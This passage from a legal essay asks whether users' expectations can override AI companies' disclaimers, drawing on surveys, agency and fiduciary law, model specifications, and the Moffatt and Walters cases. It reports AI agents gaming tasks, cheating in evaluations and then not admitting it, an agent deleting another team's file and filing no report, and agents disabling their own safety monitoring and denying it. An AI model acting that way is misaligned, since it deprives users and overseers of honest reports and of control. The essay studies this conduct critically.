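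At least one judge finds the method attractive. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and they answered yes. In a later case, he put one question to three models ten times each to see whether the answers would agree.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, raise two objections to courts consulting language models. They found that small changes to a prompt or to a model's settings could flip the answer, often in ways that would change who won the case. They also question whether the answer measures the right thing, and compare the practice to finding the temperature of the sun by polling people who eat breakfast cereal, which would fail however large and careful the poll was.

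Newer models may well give steadier answers than the ones in these experiments, so the objection about reliability could fade. The other objection is harder to remove because, on the descriptive reading, a survey of users measures what the court wants to know, and a model only predicts the survey's result. Researchers could check such predictions against real surveys on familiar topics, and if they matched, a court might accept them as a cheaper substitute. For a product released last month, though, there would be little survey data to check them against. It would also be awkward to ask ChatGPT what its users are entitled to from OpenAI, so a court that used a model at all should probably choose one from a company with no interest in the case.

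### People think the fine print binds them

Even if a court runs a good survey, the results may not help consumers, because in a series of experiments ordinary people took unread terms more seriously than lawyers do.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, gave 57 laypeople and 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools a story about a car buyer called William. A salesperson offers him "No Fee Financing" and tells him he will pay no fees, but the contract, which he signs without reading, charges $2.99 for every payment.

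| Share who agreed | Laypeople | Legally trained |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 32% | 21% |

The samples are small, and people with elite law degrees differ from online survey-takers in more ways than their training. Still, the gap on the legal question is large. The two groups did not differ significantly on fairness, so the laypeople seem to have thought that the law would treat William unfairly.

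That belief affects what people do. In a second experiment, 73% of those who read a story like William's said they would just pay. When the contract in the story didn't mention fees, only 15% said so and 57% mentioned legal action, although the seller had lied equally in both versions. In a further experiment with about 300 people, 15% of those who read William's story mentioned legal action, compared with 52% of those who also learned that his state's law might let him escape a term that contradicted what the seller had told him.

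Wilkinson-Ryan had found similar attitudes in 2014 in a case where the seller had not lied. One hundred people read about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. When the contract had two pages, 76% thought it reasonable to expect him to read it. When it had fifteen, only 34% did. But the length barely affected whether they thought he had consented, with 86% saying yes for the short contract and 82% for the long one.

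Two of her other experiments help explain this. In one, 149 people judged whether a customer had agreed to an unfavourable clause in an insurance policy or a car warranty. They were more willing to say yes if they knew the clause had since cost the customer money. The effect was clear for the warranty and borderline for the insurance. In the other, 120 people said on average that they would read 65% of a credit card contract, but that the average consumer would read 33%. It's easier to blame Kevin if you believe you would have read those pages yourself. This is the opposite of the sympathy that critics of the insurance doctrine fear from judges and juries.

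*The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) reports that disclosing a harsh term did not change what people chose beforehand, but made them assume afterwards that it was enforceable.

An AI company's lawyer could use this evidence to argue that, if the test is what ordinary consumers expect, and they expect courts to enforce whatever they clicked on, then hardly anyone reasonably expects to escape a disclaimer. Hoffman takes the possibility seriously. He suggests that consumers as a class might even prefer courts to hold people to the literal wording, though they would want to escape it themselves. A lawyer also can't assume that consumers side with one another, since the 2008 study by Solan and colleagues found no general preference for or against readings that favoured insurance companies.

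The argument confuses people's beliefs about courts with their beliefs about the product. When Furth-Matzkin and Sommers varied the stories, the seller's lie did not significantly affect whether people thought the customer had to pay, had consented or had fair notice. But it did make them more likely to say that the customer had been reasonable to assume there would be no fee. Keeton's rule and comment 5 both concern that assumption, not whether people think a court would protect it. People are often badly informed about what a court would do.

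Participants in these experiments had also just learned what the contract said. In *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?*, Sommers (2024) instead asked 1,071 American adults about their rights without showing them a clause. Over 97% had an account with a company that requires arbitration, such as Netflix, yet most did not know that they had agreed to it, and many presumed that they could still go to court. If a company showed these people the clause first, they would probably say that they were bound by it. A court that wants to know what users expect should therefore ask them before showing them anything.

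### What to ask about an AI assistant

General polls about whether people trust AI would be of limited use in a lawsuit. Someone can distrust chatbots in general and still assume that the one she uses won't take money to change its answers. Survey questions would have to be about the assistant's conduct, and they would differ by subject.

Accuracy is the easiest expectation to establish. A survey would probably find that most people expect some errors, and the normative reading would give much the same answer. It would be more useful to ask whether people expect the assistant to report accurately what it has just done, such as buying a ticket.

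On confidentiality, a court would have to ask separately about storage and about each group that might read the conversations. A user might expect the company to store her conversations, be unsure whether its staff can read them, and be astonished if an advertiser could. The Facebook experiment suggests that people are right about many of these points and badly wrong about a few, which are the ones that matter in court.

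Paid influence and loyalty are harder to ask about without suggesting the answer. "Do you expect the assistant to be on your side?" encourages nearly everyone to say yes. A better question would describe a conflict of interest, such as a hotel paying for recommendations, and ask what the assistant would do. Even then, someone who had never thought about the matter would form her expectation during the survey. Her answer would be some evidence of what she finds natural, but it wouldn't show that she relied on that expectation when she signed up.

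#### Advertising and bad experience

Advertising can raise users' expectations. If a company tells people that its assistant works only for them, it can hardly complain when they believe it, and under comment 5, what a business has told its customers counts. But a user may have formed her idea of AI assistants from a rival's television campaign, from news coverage or from films. It would be unfair to hold a small developer to expectations that a larger one created, unless the court thought that every developer should meet them. A survey can deal with part of this problem by recording which advertisements each person has seen.

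Bad experience lowers users' expectations, which is the greater danger. If most assistants began to favour paying advertisers without saying so, users would gradually come to expect it. On the descriptive reading, the practice would become lawful because it had become common, so early adopters would face a legal risk that later ones would not.

The US Supreme Court considered the same problem in *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case about telephone numbers. It imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said that judges would then have to ask what privacy people should be able to expect, because the government itself had lowered their expectations. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that had taught its users to expect little.

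### One survey, decided both ways

The choice of reading could decide a case, as in this invented example. A company's terms say that "responses may include content from our partners". A user asks the assistant for a hotel, takes its first suggestion and later learns that the hotel paid to be suggested. The clause could mean that labelled advertisements may appear beside an answer, or that unlabelled paid suggestions may appear within the answer itself, so it is unclear enough for section 4(d) to apply.

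The court commissions a survey of 1,000 regular users. The survey describes the hotel's payment without showing them the clause, and asks whether they would expect the assistant to mention the payment. Of these users, 580 say yes. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so a majority of regular users would expect the assistant to mention it.

If a simple majority is enough, the user wins on the descriptive reading. If the court requires two-thirds, neither side wins on the survey, and the outcome depends on the fallback rule. The user would lose under Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz's rule, assuming that she has to prove her reading, but win under the Restatement's tie-breaker, contra proferentem, which interprets unclear terms against the party that drafted them.

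Suppose also that 400 of the 1,000 had seen an advertisement calling the assistant "always on your side". Of these, 296 (74%) expected disclosure, compared with 284 (47%) of the 600 who hadn't seen it. The second figure is too close to half to show a majority either way. Suppose too that the court repeats the survey five years later, after undisclosed payments have become normal in the industry, and only 310 of 1,000 people say they expect disclosure.

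| Invented survey result | Descriptive, simple majority | Descriptive, two-thirds needed | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% of all users expect disclosure | User wins | Fallback rule decides | User probably wins |
| 74% of those who saw the advertisement | User wins | User wins | User probably wins |
| 47% of those who did not | Fallback rule decides | Fallback rule decides | User probably wins |
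| 31% of all users, five years later | Company wins | Company wins | User probably wins |

On the normative reading, the judge would treat these percentages as background. She would ask whether the user could have discovered the payment, whether knowing about it would have affected the user's choice, how hard it would have been to add a line disclosing it, and whether the company had any legitimate reason to hide it. Those answers would stay the same even if people became more cynical over the next five years.

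The normative reading gives the judge back much of the discretion that surveys were supposed to remove, though a differently worded survey could limit it. Laypeople and lawyers disagreed about what a court would do to William, but most of both groups thought it unfair to make him pay. The court in the hotel case could likewise ask people whether they would predict that the company would conceal the payment, and also whether concealing it would be fair. If 85% still called it unfair in the fifth year, when only 31% expected to be told, the judge would have some evidence that her standard was more than her own opinion.

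## What the baseline would contain: honesty and not acting against the user

Questions about fairness could help a judge settle one dispute over one hotel, but a baseline has to bind every developer, including those whose users nobody has surveyed. A duty is a good candidate for it if it meets four conditions:

- Nearly all users assume that the assistant will behave this way.
- A term allowing the opposite would surprise them.
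- The developer can influence whether the assistant behaves this way.
- A court can recognise a breach.

Near-universal agreement is a stricter standard than Keeton's, which required only that an ordinary customer would expect the cover. The stricter standard seems right for a rule covering very different products. The condition about surprise excludes weakly held expectations. Most subscribers probably assume that the price will stay the same next month, but a term letting the company raise it would surprise hardly any of them. The condition about influence addresses the critics' fear of compulsory insurance. It requires influence rather than control because no developer can yet guarantee what its model will do. The last condition excludes duties too vague for judges to apply without guessing.

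Nobody seems to have surveyed users on most of the likely candidates, so any judgment about what people assume is still an estimate.

| Candidate duty | Nearly all users assume it | A contrary term would surprise them | Developer can influence it | Court can recognise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not denying that it is an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the transcript |
| Not misreporting its work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the logs survive |
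| Disclosing paid influence | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, from payment records |
| Not secretly serving an operator against the user | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Usually, from the operator's instructions |
| Staying within its permissions | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes for stated limits, less often for implied ones |
| Being accurate | No | No | Partly | Only with an agreed error rate |
| Not flattering the user | Some do | Not much | Yes | Rarely from one conversation |

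### The duties that pass

Someone who sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person wants a true answer, and a term allowing the assistant to claim to be human would be extraordinary. Before release, developers can ask a model this question in thousands of wordings and count how often it falsely denies being an AI. The duty to answer truthfully needs an exception for users who ask for fiction, such as a detective story in which the assistant plays the inspector.

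A duty not to misreport work matters most for agents, because a user who hands over a task often sees only the final message. A court can compare that message with the system's own log of what it did and found, without deciding whether a program can lie. If the subscriber's agent logged her $900 ticket as non-refundable, the message calling it refundable is a breach. It is also a breach if the agent wrote that it had checked the fare rules but the log shows that it never opened them, even if its guess was otherwise honest. Because the developer holds the log, the duty would be hard to enforce unless the developer had to keep the log for a reasonable time and show it to a user who complained.

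*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of undisclosed paid influence. A user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller. She loses $25 and has no reason to suspect anything, since the price was within her limit. The developer has full control over this because it signed the deal, which is also evidence of the influence. It is doubtful whether users assume their agent has no such deals, since people who use free services are used to advertising. But they are used to ads they can see, and a developer could comply by adding one line to the answer that discloses the deal.

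The duty not to act against users on an operator's instructions needs a narrow definition. An airline's chatbot may refuse to discuss other airlines, and few passengers would mind or be surprised. But it may not tell passengers who are owed a refund that they have no right to one, even if the airline instructs it to. Operators give such instructions in writing, so a court could read them. Deciding who should pay would be harder, because the operator wrote the instruction and the developer's model followed it. A developer that trained its model to refuse such instructions and banned them in its contracts with operators has arguably met the baseline, even if one operator got around both safeguards.

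Permissions raise a problem the law has long dealt with for people who act on behalf of others. As Riedl and Desai explain, such a person's authority includes whatever she reasonably understands the task to require. Someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. If her limit is $100 and the document must arrive by 10 a.m., she can probably pay one courier $95 even if another charges $75. If she spends $150, she owes the extra $50. Stated limits like this suit software well because the developer can enforce them outside the model, with a payment system that rejects anything over the limit.

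Implied limits are harder to apply than stated ones. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Perhaps nobody had told it not to, but a sensible person would have asked first. Yet the price might have been reasonable during a bird flu outbreak. A cautious court would enforce a user's stated limits, and would enforce implied ones only when the agent did something no reasonable person would have thought the user wanted.

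### Accuracy, deception and flattery

The baseline should not include a guarantee of accuracy, because users know that chatbots make mistakes and because the guarantee would have bad effects. If an assistant answered 1,000 questions about airline fares, it might get 30 wrong, 28 because it misread the rules and two where its log contradicts what it told the user. A guarantee would produce 30 claims, and the developer's cheapest response might be to stop answering questions about fares, which would leave 970 people without a correct answer. A duty not to deceive would produce two claims, both about a problem the developer can work on without withdrawing the service.

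Both duties apply when an assistant states a guess as a certainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts truthfulness about uncertainty as part of honesty. A court could seldom detect this failure in a single answer, but it can be measured over many. If an assistant says it is 90% sure in 1,000 cases and is right in only 600, it is misdescribing its own reliability, even if its answer in the case before the court was right. Such evidence would be more useful to a regulator or in a class action than to a single customer.

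Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, traces it to two causes. The first is that developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters reward answers that agree with them, whatever the company's business model. The second is that a company that earns more when users stay longer has a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

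A user should not be able to sue because an AI assistant told her that her mediocre poem was wonderful. She may have half expected the flattery, and no judge could say how much praise the poem deserved. But developers can influence how much their assistants flatter users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and the model validated harmful ideas. The company acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic" and withdrew the update within days (Lange, 2026, *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*).

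Lange's distinction between kinds of training signal helps identify which part of the problem belongs in a baseline. A developer that trains on user satisfaction is using an imperfect measure of what is good for users, and at first this is a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows the measure is failing and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce the time people spend with the product. Internal emails and test results could prove that decision, even where no one could prove that a particular compliment was insincere. So the baseline does not cover flattery in general, but it could cover a developer's decision to keep it even though it harms users.

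### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies' behaviour specifications already cover much of this. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, now rests on five values: the model should follow what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people choose for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America, honesty covers both what the model knows and what it does, which includes an agent's reports on its own work.

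OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. Only the Model Spec itself can set rules at the top level, called root. Users can explicitly switch off user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that give way to context. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions line by line and regrets that the rule that the model should control and communicate its side effects moved from root to user level. The move may change little in practice, because users could already alter much of this behaviour. It would be acceptable in a baseline, because someone who tells an agent not to bother her with details has chosen to know less, like a policyholder whose insurer explained the exclusion before the sale.

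The new version also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. It also limits how far the model should act on its own view of what is good for a user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user may later regret an angry email. The model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

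Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with operators. They can restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but they cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not help an operator break the law at users' expense, for example by collecting their data without authorization, and it should not manipulate them through tactics such as false urgency. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute rule but describes it as close to one.

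OpenAI's equivalent depends on the level of each rule. Operators, which OpenAI calls developers, direct their own applications within boundaries that the company sets. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A court would find the rules easier to apply, because a judge can use "never deny being an AI" as a test but not "have good character." The most useful part of Anthropic's document for this purpose is therefore its short list of fixed protections.

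Since neither document is part of the consumer contract, a user would have to rely on it as a public promise. OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which sounds fairly firm. But in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says the Spec describes "how we want our models to behave", and "want" expresses a hope, not a statement of fact that could bind a seller. OpenAI also said when it released the update that its current models do not yet fully live up to the document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. It would be hard to argue that a customer could reasonably rely on a standard that the company had just said its models did not fully meet.

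Some company statements are firmer because they describe the company's conduct rather than the model's. OpenAI states that it sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Anthropic states that operators cannot turn Claude against its users. If a court found that OpenAI did no such training, or that Anthropic had sold an operator an exemption, the statement would be false, and the company could not blame the uncertainty of machine learning.

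The documents could also serve as evidence of what the baseline contains, even where they aren't binding. A company that has published a rule against its model denying that it is an AI can't easily tell a judge that it has no influence over such denials, or that users should have expected them. A smaller developer with no behaviour specification would find it harder to call the rule odd once two of the largest companies had adopted it.

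### How often agents fall short

Gray Swan, a security startup that tests AI models, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

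| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating includes more than deceiving a user. An agent can also cheat by tampering with the program that scores its work, or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Some cheating would breach the baseline directly. Faisal describes an agent assigned to free space in shared storage that deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent exceeded its permissions and failed to disclose the most important fact.

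Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the percentages probably overstate how often it happens in everyday use. The differences between models are more informative. Three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same benchmark, which is hard to explain unless the way a company builds and trains a model has a large effect. This is good evidence for the condition about influence.

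*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model the institute analysed sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates over 475 runs for each model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, both since replaced by newer models. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and the institute concluded that training methods substantially shape the behaviour.

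The institute also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models that had cheated did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules, and the institute's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. But the result counts against any scheme that relies on an agent's own account. The models' written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating, so it was not dependable evidence either, and a court would need the record of the agent's actions.

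An incident at OpenAI shows the same thing outside a test. The company disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring. One of them then denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. The agents were doing internal coding work, and OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI could establish that the denial was false because it was the user, the developer and the owner of the monitoring system at once, whereas a subscriber at home has only the agent's message.

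Reports from ordinary users are much rougher evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into categories. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, while 622 reports describe destructive actions, and a report can fall into both. The classifier rated 78.8% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so the data can't show how often these problems occur. The complaints do suggest that users most often feel let down over permissions, at least among the programmers who post on the sites the project searched.

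With rates like these, a duty that treated every failure as a breach would put every developer in breach immediately, but that may matter less than it seems if the remedy is compensation. Suppose a developer's agents make 10 million purchases a year, with an average loss of $50 whenever an agent misreports one. If 5% of the reports are false, full compensation costs $25 million, or $2.50 a purchase. If 0.1% are false, it costs $500,000, or five cents a purchase. A strict rule would then reward the careful developer without a judge having to decide whether the careless one had tried hard enough. A fault-based rule, limited to deception that the developer built in or knowingly left in place, would cost everybody less but be harder for a user to prove. The strict rule looks reasonable for paid agents that handle money, but for a free chatbot it would again leave subscribers paying for everyone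 else.

### Loyalty without a promise

A lawyer could argue, without relying on users' expectations, that the developer owes users a fiduciary duty. This is the duty of someone entrusted with another's interests, such as a trustee, to put those interests first. It would go further than the baseline. It could also create an obligation where striking out a term does not, because it comes from the relationship between developer and user.

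The duty not to act against the person you serve is clearest in agency law. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under her control. Everything the agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. In Riedl and Desai's example, a buyer gives an agent $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the buyer $10,000 and keep the difference. According to the official commentary on agency law, a general duty of loyalty means the principal need not list everything the agent must not do. Users of AI agents need this protection more than most people, since they give short instructions and rarely foresee what could go wrong.

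But Riedl and Desai don't think a program is an agent in this sense, because a legal agent consents to the role and behaves well partly to avoid liability, and software does neither. Instead, they use agency law as a model for better training, and argue that the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness leave out loyalty to the user. An assistant that picks the $450 seller may be polite, harmless and truthful about the price it paid without being loyal to the user.

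Software can't consent to be a user's agent, but the company that runs it could. If OpenAI uses its own system to buy a ticket on a subscriber's instruction, it looks rather like a travel agent that uses a computer. OpenAI would reply that it sold her a tool and that she did the buying, as its sentence on transactions implies. The consumer terms contain no express denial that the company is her agent, so a court would have some room to decide.

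### Duties that arise from design

Lange's paper on fiduciary obligation offers a theory based on three features of the relationship between a developer and a long-term user, rather than on agency. The developer has continuing discretion over things that matter to her, such as her attention and mental health. She cannot protect herself, because she sees neither the training nor the monitoring. And she comes to rely on the system as it accumulates her history.

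Lange accepts that these features are not enough on their own, since an employer has similar power over an employee without being a fiduciary. A fiduciary must also undertake to act in the other person's interest, and Lange argues that developers do this through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user, and invites her to rely on that. In his account, fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even where their contracts disavow them. If courts agreed, this would defeat the disclaimers more thoroughly than any version of the insurance doctrine.

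Four duties follow, and Lange applies each to how a developer runs its business:

- **Loyalty** forbids putting the developer's interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's. Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement figures from those that design the assistant's behaviour.
- **Care** includes a duty to find out. A developer that could detect gradual harm across many conversations, such as growing dependence, and doesn't look is in breach even if nothing could have prevented the harm.
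- **Good faith** limits the purposes for which a developer may revise a system that people rely on.
- **Candour** requires it to tell users about material facts, including later changes to the model or its memory.

All four duties apply once the relationship crosses the threshold, but a companion app must do more to meet them than a productivity tool. Lange thinks ordinary use of a general-purpose assistant crosses that threshold if someone has used the assistant for months, customized it and entrusted it with personal context.

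The weak point is the undertaking. A good car salesman is attentive too, but a buyer who mistakes this for loyalty doesn't make him a fiduciary. Lange answers that a car sale is one exchange, while an assistant provides continuing support. That is persuasive for an app marketed as a friend, but less so for ChatGPT when someone uses it to tidy spreadsheets, even every day for years.

The theory would also do little for the subscriber with the $900 ticket. Unless a commission influenced the purchase, the agent's mistake involved no conflict of interest, and Lange aims his measures at how companies organize themselves, not at individual legal remedies. The theory would help her more with a conflict of interest, though she might never discover it. Under the duty of loyalty, a conflict of interest is a breach whether or not it does harm, just as a trustee is in breach if she invests the trust's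 money in her own venture, even if the venture succeeds. In Riedl and Desai's example, the deal with the seller would be a breach regardless of the $25.

### Companions that change overnight

Lange's companion paper concerns a harm that neither honesty nor accuracy covers. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed sexually explicit roleplay. Users who had known their companions for months then described them as cold, or as a different person. Character.AI, another such app, tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024, and characters became evasive.

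Lange thinks the problem is who holds power. If a friend turns cold, one can confront him, and he has to answer for it. An AI companion's behaviour depends on a company outside the conversation, which can rewrite or end the companion and never has to explain itself there. So Lange considers it wrong, other things being equal, to design a product that cultivates the commitments of a personal relationship while keeping that power, because this creates expectations that the arrangement cannot support.

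A duty not to change the companion would fail the four conditions, though this sounds like a reasonable expectations argument. Users of any software know about updates, and a term permitting them would surprise few people. A court would also struggle to decide when a personality had changed too much. Worse, the duty could have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing the flattering version of ChatGPT, since users had already used that version too. A duty to give notice does better, because a user who has confided in a companion for a year probably assumes that the company will not replace it without telling her, the company can easily warn her, and a judge can tell whether it did. The duty would need an exception for urgent safety fixes.

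### Can a company put its users first?

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that the law treat online companies as "information fiduciaries" of the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen wrote a well-known critique of the idea in 2019. Lange lists their concerns as structural conflict, enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label would crowd out stronger measures.

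Company directors already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders, which creates a structural conflict with any duty to users. A company that sells advertising profits from keeping users on its site, whereas a doctor does not profit from keeping a patient ill. How far this conflict applies to AI depends on who pays. A subscriber on a flat fee costs the developer more the more she uses the assistant, so the developer wants her to renew but not to spend more time chatting. The maker of a free assistant that carries advertising has the same incentive as a social network to keep people using it.

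Lange answers the critique by limiting his claim to long-term assistants and presenting it as a complement to regulation. This partly addresses the worry about the label, although he can't control what legislators do with it. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Fiduciaries must eliminate such a conflict if they can, or else neutralise it so that it cannot affect their judgment, and must stop the activity if they can do neither. Lange thinks current methods struggle to separate engagement from what developers train assistants to do. On his account, a company that cannot separate them has to stop. It is hard to imagine an American judge ordering that based on a product's friendly tone.

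Because an assistant serves so many people, it also faces conflicts between users that the older fiduciaries mostly avoid. Two people bidding for the same flat may both ask the same assistant how high to go. A lawyer would have to turn one of them away. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. An assistant can't be loyal to both bidders, but it can be honest with both, keep their limits confidential and take no money from the seller. The baseline is easier to apply here than a duty of loyalty because it never requires the developer to put anyone first.

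Scholars also disagree about what fiduciary duties are. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that they are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them. Lange notes this view in a footnote but does not try to settle the dispute. The dispute matters because parties can normally replace a default. If Easterbrook and Fischel are right, a developer might be able to end the duty with one sentence in its terms stating that it is not the user's fiduciary. The law partly supports each side. Delaware allows the members of a limited liability company to remove fiduciary duties by agreement, though not the duty of good faith, while trust law generally won't let a trustee contract out of liability for bad faith.

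Even on the contractual view, a court would have to consider what users and developers would have agreed to. Users might well have accepted a company that pursued its own interests in return for a cheap or free assistant. They are much less likely to have agreed to be deceived, and a developer that wanted permission to deceive them would have had to ask for it openly, as an insurer must under Keeton's exception.

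## What courts have done with AI companies' disclaimers

No court appears to have held an AI company to a duty of honesty or loyalty because its users expected it. But judges have begun to decide how far warnings and disclaimers protect a company when its chatbot gets something wrong. How much we can learn from each case depends on the stage it reached. A complaint contains only allegations. If the defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim based on them (a ruling on the pleadings). A judgment decides who wins. Among the best-known chatbot disputes, one in British Columbia and one in Georgia have reached judgment.

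### A refund rule that a chatbot got wrong

The closest match to the subscriber's $900 ticket is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about lower fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the lower fare six days after the death. The airline refused because its actual rule did not allow applications after the trip.

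The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The airline also denied liability for its chatbot's answers and relied on its tariff, the published terms for carrying passengers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the denial of liability for the chatbot "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

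The tariff could have tested a company's terms against a customer's expectation, but Air Canada never filed the relevant part, so Rivers held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. In Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email thread among legal scholars, one contributor wondered whether the missing conditions included an entire agreement clause (also called a merger clause) and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a Canadian consumer. The decision leaves both points open.

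Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who reasonably relied on a careless false statement. That differs in principle from enforcing a promise, but here the sum was the same as if Rivers had held the airline to what its chatbot had said.

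The decision is final but has little authority. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and another member of the email thread thought the tribunal had analysed the problem rather superficially. American courts recognise the same kind of claim, generally against people who supply information in the course of business, but they don't have to follow a Canadian tribunal. The subscriber's case would also be harder because OpenAI's agent misstated another company's rule, not its own as Air Canada's chatbot did, and because OpenAI would certainly file its terms.

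### A false accusation that its reader did not believe

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a Georgia case in which warnings helped OpenAI. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that a gun rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, which said the group had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, though Walters had nothing to do with the case.

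Riehl confirmed within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. The ABA Journal reports that he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

OpenAI pointed to the warnings in its terms when it asked the court to dismiss the case, and lost that motion in January 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). In May 2025, once both sides had gathered evidence, the judge gave OpenAI summary judgment, meaning that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She had three reasons:

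- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and ChatGPT had just warned him that it could not read the document.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. His argument that it should never have released a chatbot that it knew would make errors amounted, in the judge's view, to liability without fault. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users both counted in its favour.
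- Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted under questioning.

Walters had no contract with OpenAI covering this conversation, so OpenAI's terms could not have waived his rights. The warnings mattered because they affected what Riehl believed and because they were some evidence that OpenAI had taken care. In Keeton's terms, Riehl resembled a customer whose insurance agent had explained the exclusion before the sale.

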